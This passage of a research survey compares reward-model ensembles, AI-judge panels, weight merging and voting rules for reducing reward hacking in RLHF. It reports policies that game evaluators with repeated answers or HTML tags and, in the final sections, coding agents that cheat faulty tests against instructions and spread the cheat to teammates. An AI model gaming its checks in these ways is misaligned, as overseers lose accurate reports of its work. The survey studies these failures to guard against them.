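The small model that wrote the answers produced at least one correct answer for 37 per cent of the test problems, but the answer with the highest mean score from the five judges was correct for only 10 per cent. Averaging made the scores less inflated but did not make them much better for selecting correct answers.

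### Panels of AI judges

A panel of AI judges is also an ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, 2026) used such judges to train a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. They asked an evaluator model whether each solution was correct and used its log probability for "Yes" as the reward.

When the model evaluated its own answers during training, its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, nearly matching training with the true answers. When training continued far longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to write that no other conclusion was possible.

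The researchers then used four evaluators: the model in training and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward was the average of their logarithms. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy collapsed in the same way.

Averaging logarithms gives a low probability from one evaluator more influence than averaging probabilities would. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. One very low probability would therefore have reduced the policy's reward considerably. According to Rentschler and Roberts, the policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the panel rated highly. Accuracy had also fallen when SmolLM3 was the only evaluator, so the panel included at least one evaluator with a known weakness.

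Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer only a 96 per cent probability of being correct.

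Judges from four different developers all tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states. When one judge rejected a correct answer in the main set of questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states in the training data. On questions that had not appeared in training, the trained models then refused to name 85 to 95 per cent of the former capitals they had known.

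Yue and Vance tested whether those twelve verdicts were the cause by copying one judge's rejections and changing only the twelve by hand. The Llama model refused 31 per cent of the former capitals it knew when all twelve answers were accepted, and 97 per cent when all twelve were rejected.

Conservative aggregation would not fix this kind of error, because at a given threshold it would reject even more right answers. A better judge did fix it. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only judge, the models refused none of the former capitals they had known. The five judges in the panel had only 8 to 13 billion parameters, and Rentschler and Roberts also used small evaluators. These results show a risk in using panels of similar, fairly weak judges, but they may overstate the problem for panels of the strongest current models.

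### Using disagreement to hold the policy back

The rules for combining scores use disagreement to lower a reply's score. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, used it to strengthen the KL penalty instead. Their policy maximises the average of

mean score − β × variance × (ln p − ln p₀)

where the variance is that of the members' scores for the reply. The policy can move freely where members agree, but has to stay closer to its starting probabilities where they don't.

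The paper gives the best policy as p₀ × e^(mean score / (β × variance)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This can't be quite right, because adding the same constant to every score would change the result, although it makes no difference to which policy is best. Setting the derivative to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives

p = p₀ × e^((mean score − c) / (β × variance) − 1)

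where c is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and have the same mean score, but their variances are 0.5 and 2. With β at 1, the first ends up with a probability of 74 per cent and the second with 26 per cent. The method therefore favours replies on which the members agree, even when their scores are no higher.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested the idea with ten reward models of 2 billion parameters, all trained on the same comparisons. They used the ensemble's mean score to train 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the variance-weighted one. A larger reward model then scored the results.

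The variance-weighted runs did not differ significantly from the others in average quality, but the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012. Of the variance-weighted runs, 5 per cent ended up worse than the starting policy, against 29 per cent of the others. This is useful to a developer who can afford only one training run.

Some of the benefit may come from the overall strength of the penalty, since multiplying it by the variance changes its average size as well as where it applies. However, simulations by Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that where the penalty applies also matters. Their method cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variance differed widely between replies, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when all replies had similar variances.

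Banerjee and colleagues also tried the method without an ensemble, asking a language model to give each reply a range of scores. The risk that the final policy would score below the starting one fell in all six tests, from 36 to 7 per cent in one but only from 48 to 41 per cent in another. The tests treated the middle of the language model's range as the true score, so they measured protection against noise but not against mistakes in the model's judgement.

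Shared errors are a particular danger when the KL penalty depends on the ensemble's variance. If the reward models make the same error, their variance stays low, so the penalty is weak where the policy could exploit that error. An ordinary KL penalty would have the same weight whether or not the models agree.

### Ensembles against other remedies

An ensemble takes up memory that a developer could use for one larger reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options and several methods that need only one reward model.

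SignCert-PO applies to a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of replies to each prompt. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An error in the score does most harm when it puts a reply on the wrong side of that average. SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move a reply across the average. If that change is tiny, SignCert-PO gives the reply little weight in training, or even a negative weight.

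The table gives the percentage of replies that a separate, stronger judge preferred to a reference reply written by a person.

| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
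| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble used a variance penalty, and it did worse than a single reward model on all four summarization tests. On the two instruction tests, training with one reward model left the policy worse than before, while the ensemble kept it close to where it had started. SignCert-PO had the best result of these methods in five of the six tests. (In the other, a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3 per cent.)

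This test was demanding for the ensemble because, to keep the total size equal, Ono and colleagues gave it three members, each smaller than the single reward model. Coste and colleagues used five full-sized ones. Four of the ensemble's six results also come from a single training run. But larger reward models didn't improve the ensemble's result for the smallest Pythia policy, so size doesn't fully explain its performance. The comparison gives developers with a fixed amount of memory little reason to split it among three small reward models.

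SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With the penalty's weight β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The KL penalty can also work on its own. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy trained with a single small AI judge learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Either a KL penalty or gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients during training, prevented the worst of this, and gradient regularization gave the better final accuracy.

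Another remedy is to directly penalize replies unlike the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical replies. This network predicts poorly on unusual replies, so subtracting a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score lowers their scores. The penalty can work even when every member of an ensemble would agree, because it measures how unfamiliar a reply is, not how much the members disagree.

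On school mathematics problems, best-of-512 with the reward model alone gave 71.5 per cent correct answers, down from a peak of 79.3 per cent at a smaller n. Adding the penalty raised this to 81.1 per cent. However, the penalty favours replies in a familiar format, so it can count against a good but unusual one. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar reply. This gave 22.1 per cent correct answers, against 11.0 per cent for the combined score and 1.7 per cent for the reward model alone.

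Giving an evaluator a few known answers can help more than adding judges. After their panel failed, Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and included the true answer in its instructions for 10 per cent of the problems. Accuracy then stayed stable through the same long training. With true answers for only 1 per cent of the problems, accuracy declined slightly but didn't collapse.

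Yue and Vance did not use a judge during training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, rewarded the model for giving that answer. Otherwise, they rewarded it for saying that it didn't know. On new questions, this method's average score was within 0.2 points out of 100 of the score from training with the correct answers. The models refused to answer only 9 and 11 per cent of the questions about former capitals they knew.

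A threshold of 20 was too low for one of the six combinations of model and question set, where the model was often confidently wrong. Finding a better threshold required some questions with known answers. The method also needs answers short enough to match exactly, so it does not work for summaries or advice.

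## Can an ensemble be had for the cost of one model?

An ensemble that only delays reward hacking may still be worth using if it takes little extra compute. Several methods can score a reply with little more compute than a single reward model. Most of them build every member from the same pretrained model, which reduces the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every reply the policy writes, so M separate reward models take M times the memory and computation at every training step. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed this on one GPU with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model scored a batch of 32 replies in 0.38 seconds, and four models took 1.54 seconds. Training the four took about four hours instead of one.

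Memory is often the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and five of them take up 70, not counting the policy. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used reward models of this size and could not run reinforcement learning with three separate ones. A pretrain ensemble, whose members share fewer errors, also needs a separate pretraining run for each member.

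### One network with several heads

In a reward model, a large network turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final layer, called the head, computes a score as a weighted sum of the features. If the network has T parameters and the head has H, then M separate reward models have M × (T + H) parameters, while M heads sharing one network have T + M × H. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters produces 4,096 features, so each extra head adds only about 4,000 parameters.

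Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three heads on one network with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, taking the lowest of the three scores in both cases. A gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the policies trained with each ensemble similarly. The shared network needed one pass over the comparisons, while the three separate models had three passes each, so the shared network took about a ninth of the training.

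The heads can differ only in how they weigh the features. If the network gives the same features to a reply with a real citation and a reply with an invented one, each head scores the two replies equally. Their combined scores are then also equal, whatever rule is used to combine the heads.

Training also pulls the heads towards the same solution, because for fixed features the Bradley-Terry penalty is a convex function of a head's weights (roughly, a bowl with one bottom). The heads keep their random starting differences only in directions that the comparisons don't cover, or because training stopped early. This may be why earlier work, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to actual error.

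### A small adapter for each member

Zhang and colleagues let each member change the network slightly using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin ones. Each member trains its own thin matrices and its own head. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. Thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 per cent as many.

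Adapters alone worked badly because the underlying network had never learned to score replies. So the researchers first trained the whole network with three heads on one set of comparisons, then gave each member an adapter and trained it on a second set. The members therefore share their pretraining and the first stage of their reward training, including any errors they learned in that stage.

In best-of-n with up to 200 replies, the three adapted members did about as well as three separate reward models, and both did better than three heads. In reinforcement learning, where the separate models would not fit, the adapters again did best. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with two turns, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 and the one trained with heads 4.20. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.10, so this difference could easily be chance. (The same table gives 4.16 for separate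 models, which is odd, since the researchers could not train a policy with them.)

LoRA saves memory but not much scoring time. Adapters change layers inside the network, so every member needs its own pass, while heads can share one pass because they differ only at the end.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine them into a single model by averaging each weight across them. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this with up to ten models.

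It is surprising that this works at all. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them would then blend units that do unrelated jobs. Networks trained from scratch generally can't be averaged for this reason, even if they start from the same random numbers. Finetuning, however, moves a pretrained network only a short distance, so the units keep their places. Over short distances, a score is also nearly linear in the weights:

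score(start + change) ≈ score(start) + slope × change

Averaging several weight changes then gives a score close to the average of their separate scores. In tests on summaries from new policies, averaging the weights of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores.

The researchers kept the members different by varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout, and by starting some members from earlier checkpoints of the same finetuning run. They also trained the head first, with the rest of the network frozen, so that the members would stay close enough for averaging to work.

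Averaging weights only approximates averaging scores, and the difference can help. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simple two-layer model in which each training run learns a feature with probability p. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging weights gives it a weight proportional to p², because the averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20 per cent of its influence when scores are averaged and 4 per cent when weights are averaged. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model did indeed memorise fewer of the flipped ones.

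If every run learns to reward length, though, p and p² are both 1, so weight averaging does not reduce this error, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. It also nearly removes good features that few runs learn.

In summarizing Reddit posts, a policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training data, so any bias in its labels counted as correct. Scores from a separately pretrained reward model still fell eventually during training with the average, but later than with a single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the fall further without raising the peak score.

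The researchers compared weight averaging with an ordinary ensemble using only two models, because larger ensembles required too many computing resources. Weight averaging did better in that comparison. It is still unknown how averaging the weights of six models compares with having the six score separately.

Averaging the models into one loses the disagreement signal, because a single score leaves a developer with no minimum to take or variance to subtract. A developer who keeps the original models could still run them on a sample of replies to look for disagreement. With six originals and a 1 per cent sample, scoring would take about 6 per cent more compute.

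### Averaging the weights of policies

Policies can be merged in a similar way. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, did so in three steps:

1. Train several policies separately, each with a KL penalty that ties it to a moving average of its own past weights. After every training step, the average moves 1 per cent of the way towards the current policy, so the penalty gradually lets the policy travel further.
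2. Merge the changes that training made to each policy. The changes to two policies are almost at right angles to each other, so their plain average is only about 71 per cent as long as either one. This would pull the merged policy back towards the start. The researchers instead interpolate along a sphere, which preserves the length.
3. Move the merged policy most of the way back, keeping 30 per cent of the change, and use the result as the starting point for another round.

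They trained two policies per round from Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, and compared the results with Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where 0 is a tie, a single policy with the moving average scored 0.07. The merged policy scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, and then stopped improving. Three rounds take six runs of reinforcement learning, so merging saves computation only when people use the model.

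The experiment doesn't show how much merging reduces reward hacking, because Ramé and colleagues trained with their largest reward model and had no larger one to use as a gold reward model.

Some released models, such as Cohere's Command A, use merging. Merging leaves people only one policy to rate, but the former members no longer produce separate outputs that could be combined by majority vote.

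### Growing experts inside one model and merging them

Fu and Xue create the variety inside a single reward model. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a feed-forward network. They make eight copies of this block, called experts. One expert processes every word and has a weight of 0.75. For each word, a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining 0.25. After training on human comparisons, they average the eight experts into one block, using 1,000 comparisons to tune the weights of the seven. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary reward model but takes about twice as long to train.

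When the merged reward model was trained with six active experts, the resulting policy won 36.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 21.3 per cent and tied the rest. Against a policy trained with the mean of four separate reward models, it won 22.0 per cent and lost 17.6 per cent. With four active experts, it won only 11.8 per cent against that ensemble's policy and lost 17.1 per cent. The gold score still fell after its peak, but stayed well above that of the single reward model.

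The single reward model was a weak baseline. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, it matched people's choices only 44.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The gold reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to evaluate. The merged model is less of an ensemble than it sounds, because the seven routed experts together make up only a quarter of each merged block.

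### Sending each pair of replies to one reward model

A developer can also keep several reward models and use only one at a time. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) trained a small router to choose among four public reward models, built on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The chosen model ranks two replies, and the policy learns directly from that ranking. All four models have to stay available, but only one has to run on each pair of replies.

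The router first learns from about 50,000 pairs with known human preferences, which show where each reward model tends to be right. During the policy's training, it keeps an estimate of each model's usefulness and the uncertainty of that estimate. For every pair, it draws a random value from each model's range and picks the model with the highest value, so it sometimes tries models whose usefulness is still uncertain.

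Policies trained this way beat the starting policy in 63.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions. Policies trained with the best single reward model won 61.9 per cent, and those trained with a majority vote of all four won 60.8. On school mathematics, accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 74.5 for the best single model and 74.2 for the vote. The vote probably did worse because it gave the weakest of the four models the same weight as the others.

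During training, the router could learn to favour reward models that agree with the policy, including one that the policy has begun to exploit. The router counts a choice as successful when the policy's training loss on the pair is low, and the loss is low when the policy already favours the reply that the reward model picked. If all four reward models voted, the other three could overrule the exploited one, but with routing it alone decides every pair it receives. Wu and Lu did not test for reward hacking with a gold reward model.

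In a replay of 2,939 pairs with known answers, the feedback raised the router's accuracy only from 87.9 to 88.2 per cent. The best single reward model scored 87.7 per cent.

### What the savings give up

The table compares the methods for reward models. The results come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods against one another.

| Method | Memory | Scoring time | Disagreement signal | Measured benefit |
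|---|---|---|---|---|
| M separate models | M models | M passes | Full | The standard for comparison |
| Several heads (Ahmed and colleagues) | About one model | About one pass | Only from how heads weigh the same features | Gold score similar to three separate models |
| LoRA adapters (Zhang and colleagues) | Slightly over one model | M passes | Partial | 4.35 on MT-Bench, against 4.20 for heads |
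| Averaged weights (Ramé and colleagues) | One model | One pass | None | 79.4% wins against the best single model |
| Merged experts (Fu and Xue) | One model | One pass | None | 36.4% wins and 21.3% losses against a single model |
| Routing (Wu and Lu) | M models | One pass and a small router | None | 63.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 61.9% for the best single model |

All the efficient methods except routing start from one pretrained model. They can reduce errors that arise by chance in finetuning, but every member starts with the same errors from pretraining.

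Suppose half of a reward model's error variance comes from pretraining and half from chance in finetuning. Averaging five members that share a pretrained model reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Five members with unrelated pretraining errors would reduce it to 0.2. Any disagreement among members in the lower-compute methods reflects only the finetuning half of the variance.

A developer who can run two reward models but not five could therefore finetune five copies of one pretrained model and average their weights, do the same with a pretrained model from another developer, and use the mean of the two scores. If the pretraining errors are unrelated and weight averaging works as well as score averaging, the variance falls to 0.3 with two forward passes. Once the two scores have a common zero, the gap between them again gives a rough measure of disagreement. Pretrained models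 share much of their training text, so the gain would be smaller in practice, and both averaged models would still learn any bias in the human comparisons.

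## How do several policies produce one action, and does that make it safer?

Several policies can produce one action by voting, by combining their probabilities, or by letting one member choose the action. Voting protects well against a mistake that only a minority of members make, but no way of combining policies protects against a mistake that most members share. Language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

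These methods all need members that still produce separate outputs, which policies merged by averaging their weights no longer do.

### Choosing among a few actions

Suppose the delivery robot is back at its junction, and three policies each assign a probability to turning left and to turning right.

In a *majority vote*, each member votes for the action it gives the highest probability, and every vote counts equally, however high that probability is. *Averaging probabilities* takes the mean of the three members' probabilities for each action and picks the action with the higher mean. *Averaging log-probabilities* does the same with the logarithms, which ranks the actions in the same order as multiplying the members' probabilities together. The robot can also *pick a member at random* and sample an action from that member's probabilities.

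In both cases in the table, the third member is almost certain that left is wrong. Each number in brackets is the combined probability of left, rescaled so that the probabilities of left and right sum to one.

| Rule | Two members give left 0.51, one gives it 0.01 | Two members give left 0.80, one gives it 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Left, by 2 to 1 | Left, by 2 to 1 |
| Average of probabilities | Right (0.34) | Left (0.54) |
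| Average of log-probabilities | Right (0.18) | Right (0.35) |
| Random member | Left 34% of the time | Left 54% of the time |

In the first case, two members have almost no preference and the third has a strong one. The vote counts all three equally and picks left, while both averages pick right. In the second case, the first two members clearly prefer left, so left wins the vote and the plain average. But multiplying the probabilities gives left 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0064 and right 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.0396, so right wins by a factor of six. The two actions would tie if the third member gave left a probability of about 0.06.

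The rules also differ in how much harm one faulty member can do. Suppose left is the safe turn and the third member always chooses right. The vote still picks left if the other two each give it a probability above 0.5. The average of probabilities picks left only if the other two give it a probability above 0.75 on average. Picking a member at random sends the robot right at least a third of the time. Averaging log-probabilities is the most vulnerable, because the faulty member could force a right turn by giving left a probability below about one in 10,000, even if the other two each gave it 0.99.

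Suppose instead that only the third member detects a hole in the road on the left. Then averaging log-probabilities is the best of the four rules, because it comes close to giving every member a veto. Choosing it is the same kind of bet as taking the minimum of several reward models' scores.

With more than two actions, votes can split. Suppose five policies can choose left, right or stop. Two rank them left, stop, right; two rank them right, stop, left; and the fifth ranks them stop, left, right. In a simple vote, left and right tie with two votes each. *Rank voting* gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so stop wins with 6 points against 5 for left and 4 for right. Rank voting favours compromises, which is useful when one of the actions is a harmless default.

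The classic comparison of these rules is *Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Wiering and van Hasselt (2008). They put five different learning algorithms into one agent and tested it in five mazes, four of which changed over time or hid part of the agent's surroundings. They tried majority voting, rank voting, adding the members' probabilities and multiplying them. Majority voting and multiplication did significantly better than the single algorithms. So a rule that nearly allows vetoes can work well when the members are sound and learn in different ways. The mazes gave exact rewards, though, and none of the members was hostile. (Majority voting was also the rule in the CerealBar experiment, where people rated a voting ensemble.)

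### Combining written replies

Voting on actions works because the members of an ensemble often propose the same action. Two policies that each write a 200-word summary will almost never write the same one, so developers use other methods for text.

One way to get a single output from several policies is to combine them *token by token*. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the system combines the members' probabilities for the next token, adds the chosen token to the text and gives the longer text back to every member. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) mentions an earlier system of this kind, DExperts, which combines models to make toxic text less likely. In its simple form, the method requires members to share a token vocabulary, and it always requires access to their probabilities, which companies often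 don't provide. Every member also has to run for every token.

Combining policies token by token can produce replies that no member would have written. Suppose one member would always answer "New York" and another "Los Angeles". Picking a member at random gives each city half the time. But if the system averages their probabilities at every step, the first word is "New" half the time. The second member would never have written "New", but it still has half the influence on the next word and might well continue with "Orleans", so the system can answer "New Orleans".

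Another method is to let every member finish its reply and have a reward model or an AI judge *choose one*. This requires a good chooser, but not a shared vocabulary or access to probabilities. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so a perfect chooser would have removed most of the best model's errors. Real choosers, such as Afrin and Shihab's five learned judges, fall well short of that. A policy trained against the chooser can also learn to exploit it.

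If replies end in a short answer, such as a number or an option letter, members can *vote on the final answers* and ignore differences in wording. This is simple and works with any models, but it is of little use for advice or summaries, which have no final answer to count. In the test by Manrique and colleagues, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, worse than the best model alone.

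Developers can also have one model read all the drafts and *merge* them into a new reply. This needs only the text of the drafts, and the new reply can combine the best parts of several. But the merging model writes the reply alone, so nothing guarantees that most members would agree with it. The reply may repeat a false claim that appeared in only one draft. A person who rates the merged reply is also rating the merging model's work, which makes it still harder to tell what each draft contributed.

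### When a majority does better than its members

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on voting theory, states it for an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If the voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same chance p of being right, with p above one half, then the majority is right more often as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

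For M voters, the majority's accuracy is

Σ C(M, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k), for k from (M + 1)/2 to M

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. Take three members that are each right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. Five such members would reach 83.7 per cent and nine would reach 90.1.

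The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. If three members are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

Whether the members make their errors independently matters more than their 70 per cent accuracy. Suppose 80 per cent of questions are ordinary, and each member gets 85 per cent of them right. The other 20 per cent contain a misleading detail, and each member gets only 10 per cent of those right. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but three members now reach only 75.7 per cent by voting, and nine reach 79.6 per cent. A larger committee is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions, so accuracy never gets above 80 per cent.

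*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version of this. As a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also shows that correlation between members' errors limits the benefit of voting, just as it limits the benefit of averaging scores. If that correlation, r, is 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth no more than about ten independent ones.

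That number measures how much the share of votes for the right answer varies, and it can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation r is 0.43 and the committee can never be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent voters. If each member instead has a 60 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and an 80 per cent chance on the other half, r is 0.05 and the limit is 21 voters. Yet in this second case a large enough committee would get every question right, because there is no group of questions that most members get wrong. A developer who wants to know whether more votes will help should therefore look for such questions.

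### How often language models make the same mistakes

Such questions are common. In the test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on a much larger scale, comparing 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 42 per cent in the second. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time.

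Part of this agreement must come from the questions, since exam writers try to include wrong options that look right. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. A developer who picks the most accurate models for an ensemble may therefore get less variety than one who picks weaker models.

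Models' forecasting errors are similarly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other studies, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

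In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

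All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli also tried giving more accurate models more weight and using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable labels. Across four data sets, these methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real vote and the simulated one.

The sentences were chosen to include many on which people disagreed. When nine models give the same "wrong" answer on one of these, they may share a reasonable reading that most of the 100 people did not choose. The size of the gap is therefore specific to this kind of task, though the same pattern appeared more weakly in a test with only two possible answers.

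Voting can still be useful despite these results. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but they compare it with the best of their 15 models. The average model was right on 74.6 per cent of the questions, nearly 10 points below the vote, and only four of the 15 beat the vote. In Kohli's main test, the average model scored 67.5 per cent, 4.5 points below the vote. A developer needs questions with known answers to identify the best model. Without them, a vote is a reasonable way to avoid ending up with one of the worst models.

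Ensemble members can also differ usefully without coming from different developers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) labelled speakers in city council meetings by combining three classifiers that used the same underlying model but received different inputs. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were made by that classifier alone, and the majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single classifier. Giving members different information may therefore improve a vote more than adding another model that reads the same text.

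For risky actions, a developer can require unanimity instead of a majority. If each of two policies wrongly approves a harmful action 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both approve it only 0.25 per cent of the time. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, both approve it 2.1 per cent of the time, which is more than eight times as often but still less than half the risk with one policy. But requiring unanimity also means that a single mistaken objection blocks a good action. Correlated errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a decision is right. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong.

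### Members that see one another's work

All these models answered separately. If members can read each other's work before they answer, one member's mistake can spread to the rest.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

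Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

This difference would determine whether voting helps. If three agents cheat independently, a majority cheats in about 0.5 per cent of cases when each agent cheats 4 per cent of the time, and in 99 per cent when each cheats 94 per cent of the time. Once the cheat has spread, voting is therefore slightly worse than relying on one agent.

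The 94 and 4 per cent come from teams whose members found their own cheats. Some problems may tempt agents more than others, in which case the agents who saw a cheat would have been likelier to cheat anyway. So it is important that Vaid also varied the file directly. Going from no accepted cheats in it to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in the main model, and from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1. (The 44 per cent is high because the instructions for this test told agents that passing the visible tests meant acceptance. That sentence was enough to make many agents cheat even when the file was empty.)

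Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer checked the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too, nearly always after reading that the reviewer had rejected it. They probably did so because the file contained working code for a test that no program could pass without cheating.

Communication between agents can also help. When the file contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A chat message from an honest agent pointing out the faulty test and the rule reduced this number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

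In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. This happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used in the networks, and none of the 3,055 agents working on the other cheated. Behaviour also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

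*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind in which the cheat was not planted. One hundred Gemini agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a way to fool the grader. The trick spread within 27 minutes, and 14 per cent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. About a quarter of them reported the cheating.

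A voting ensemble should therefore collect every member's proposal before any member sees another's. Members could then exchange warnings and vote again, and the developer could compare the two votes to see whether the discussion had spread an error or corrected one.

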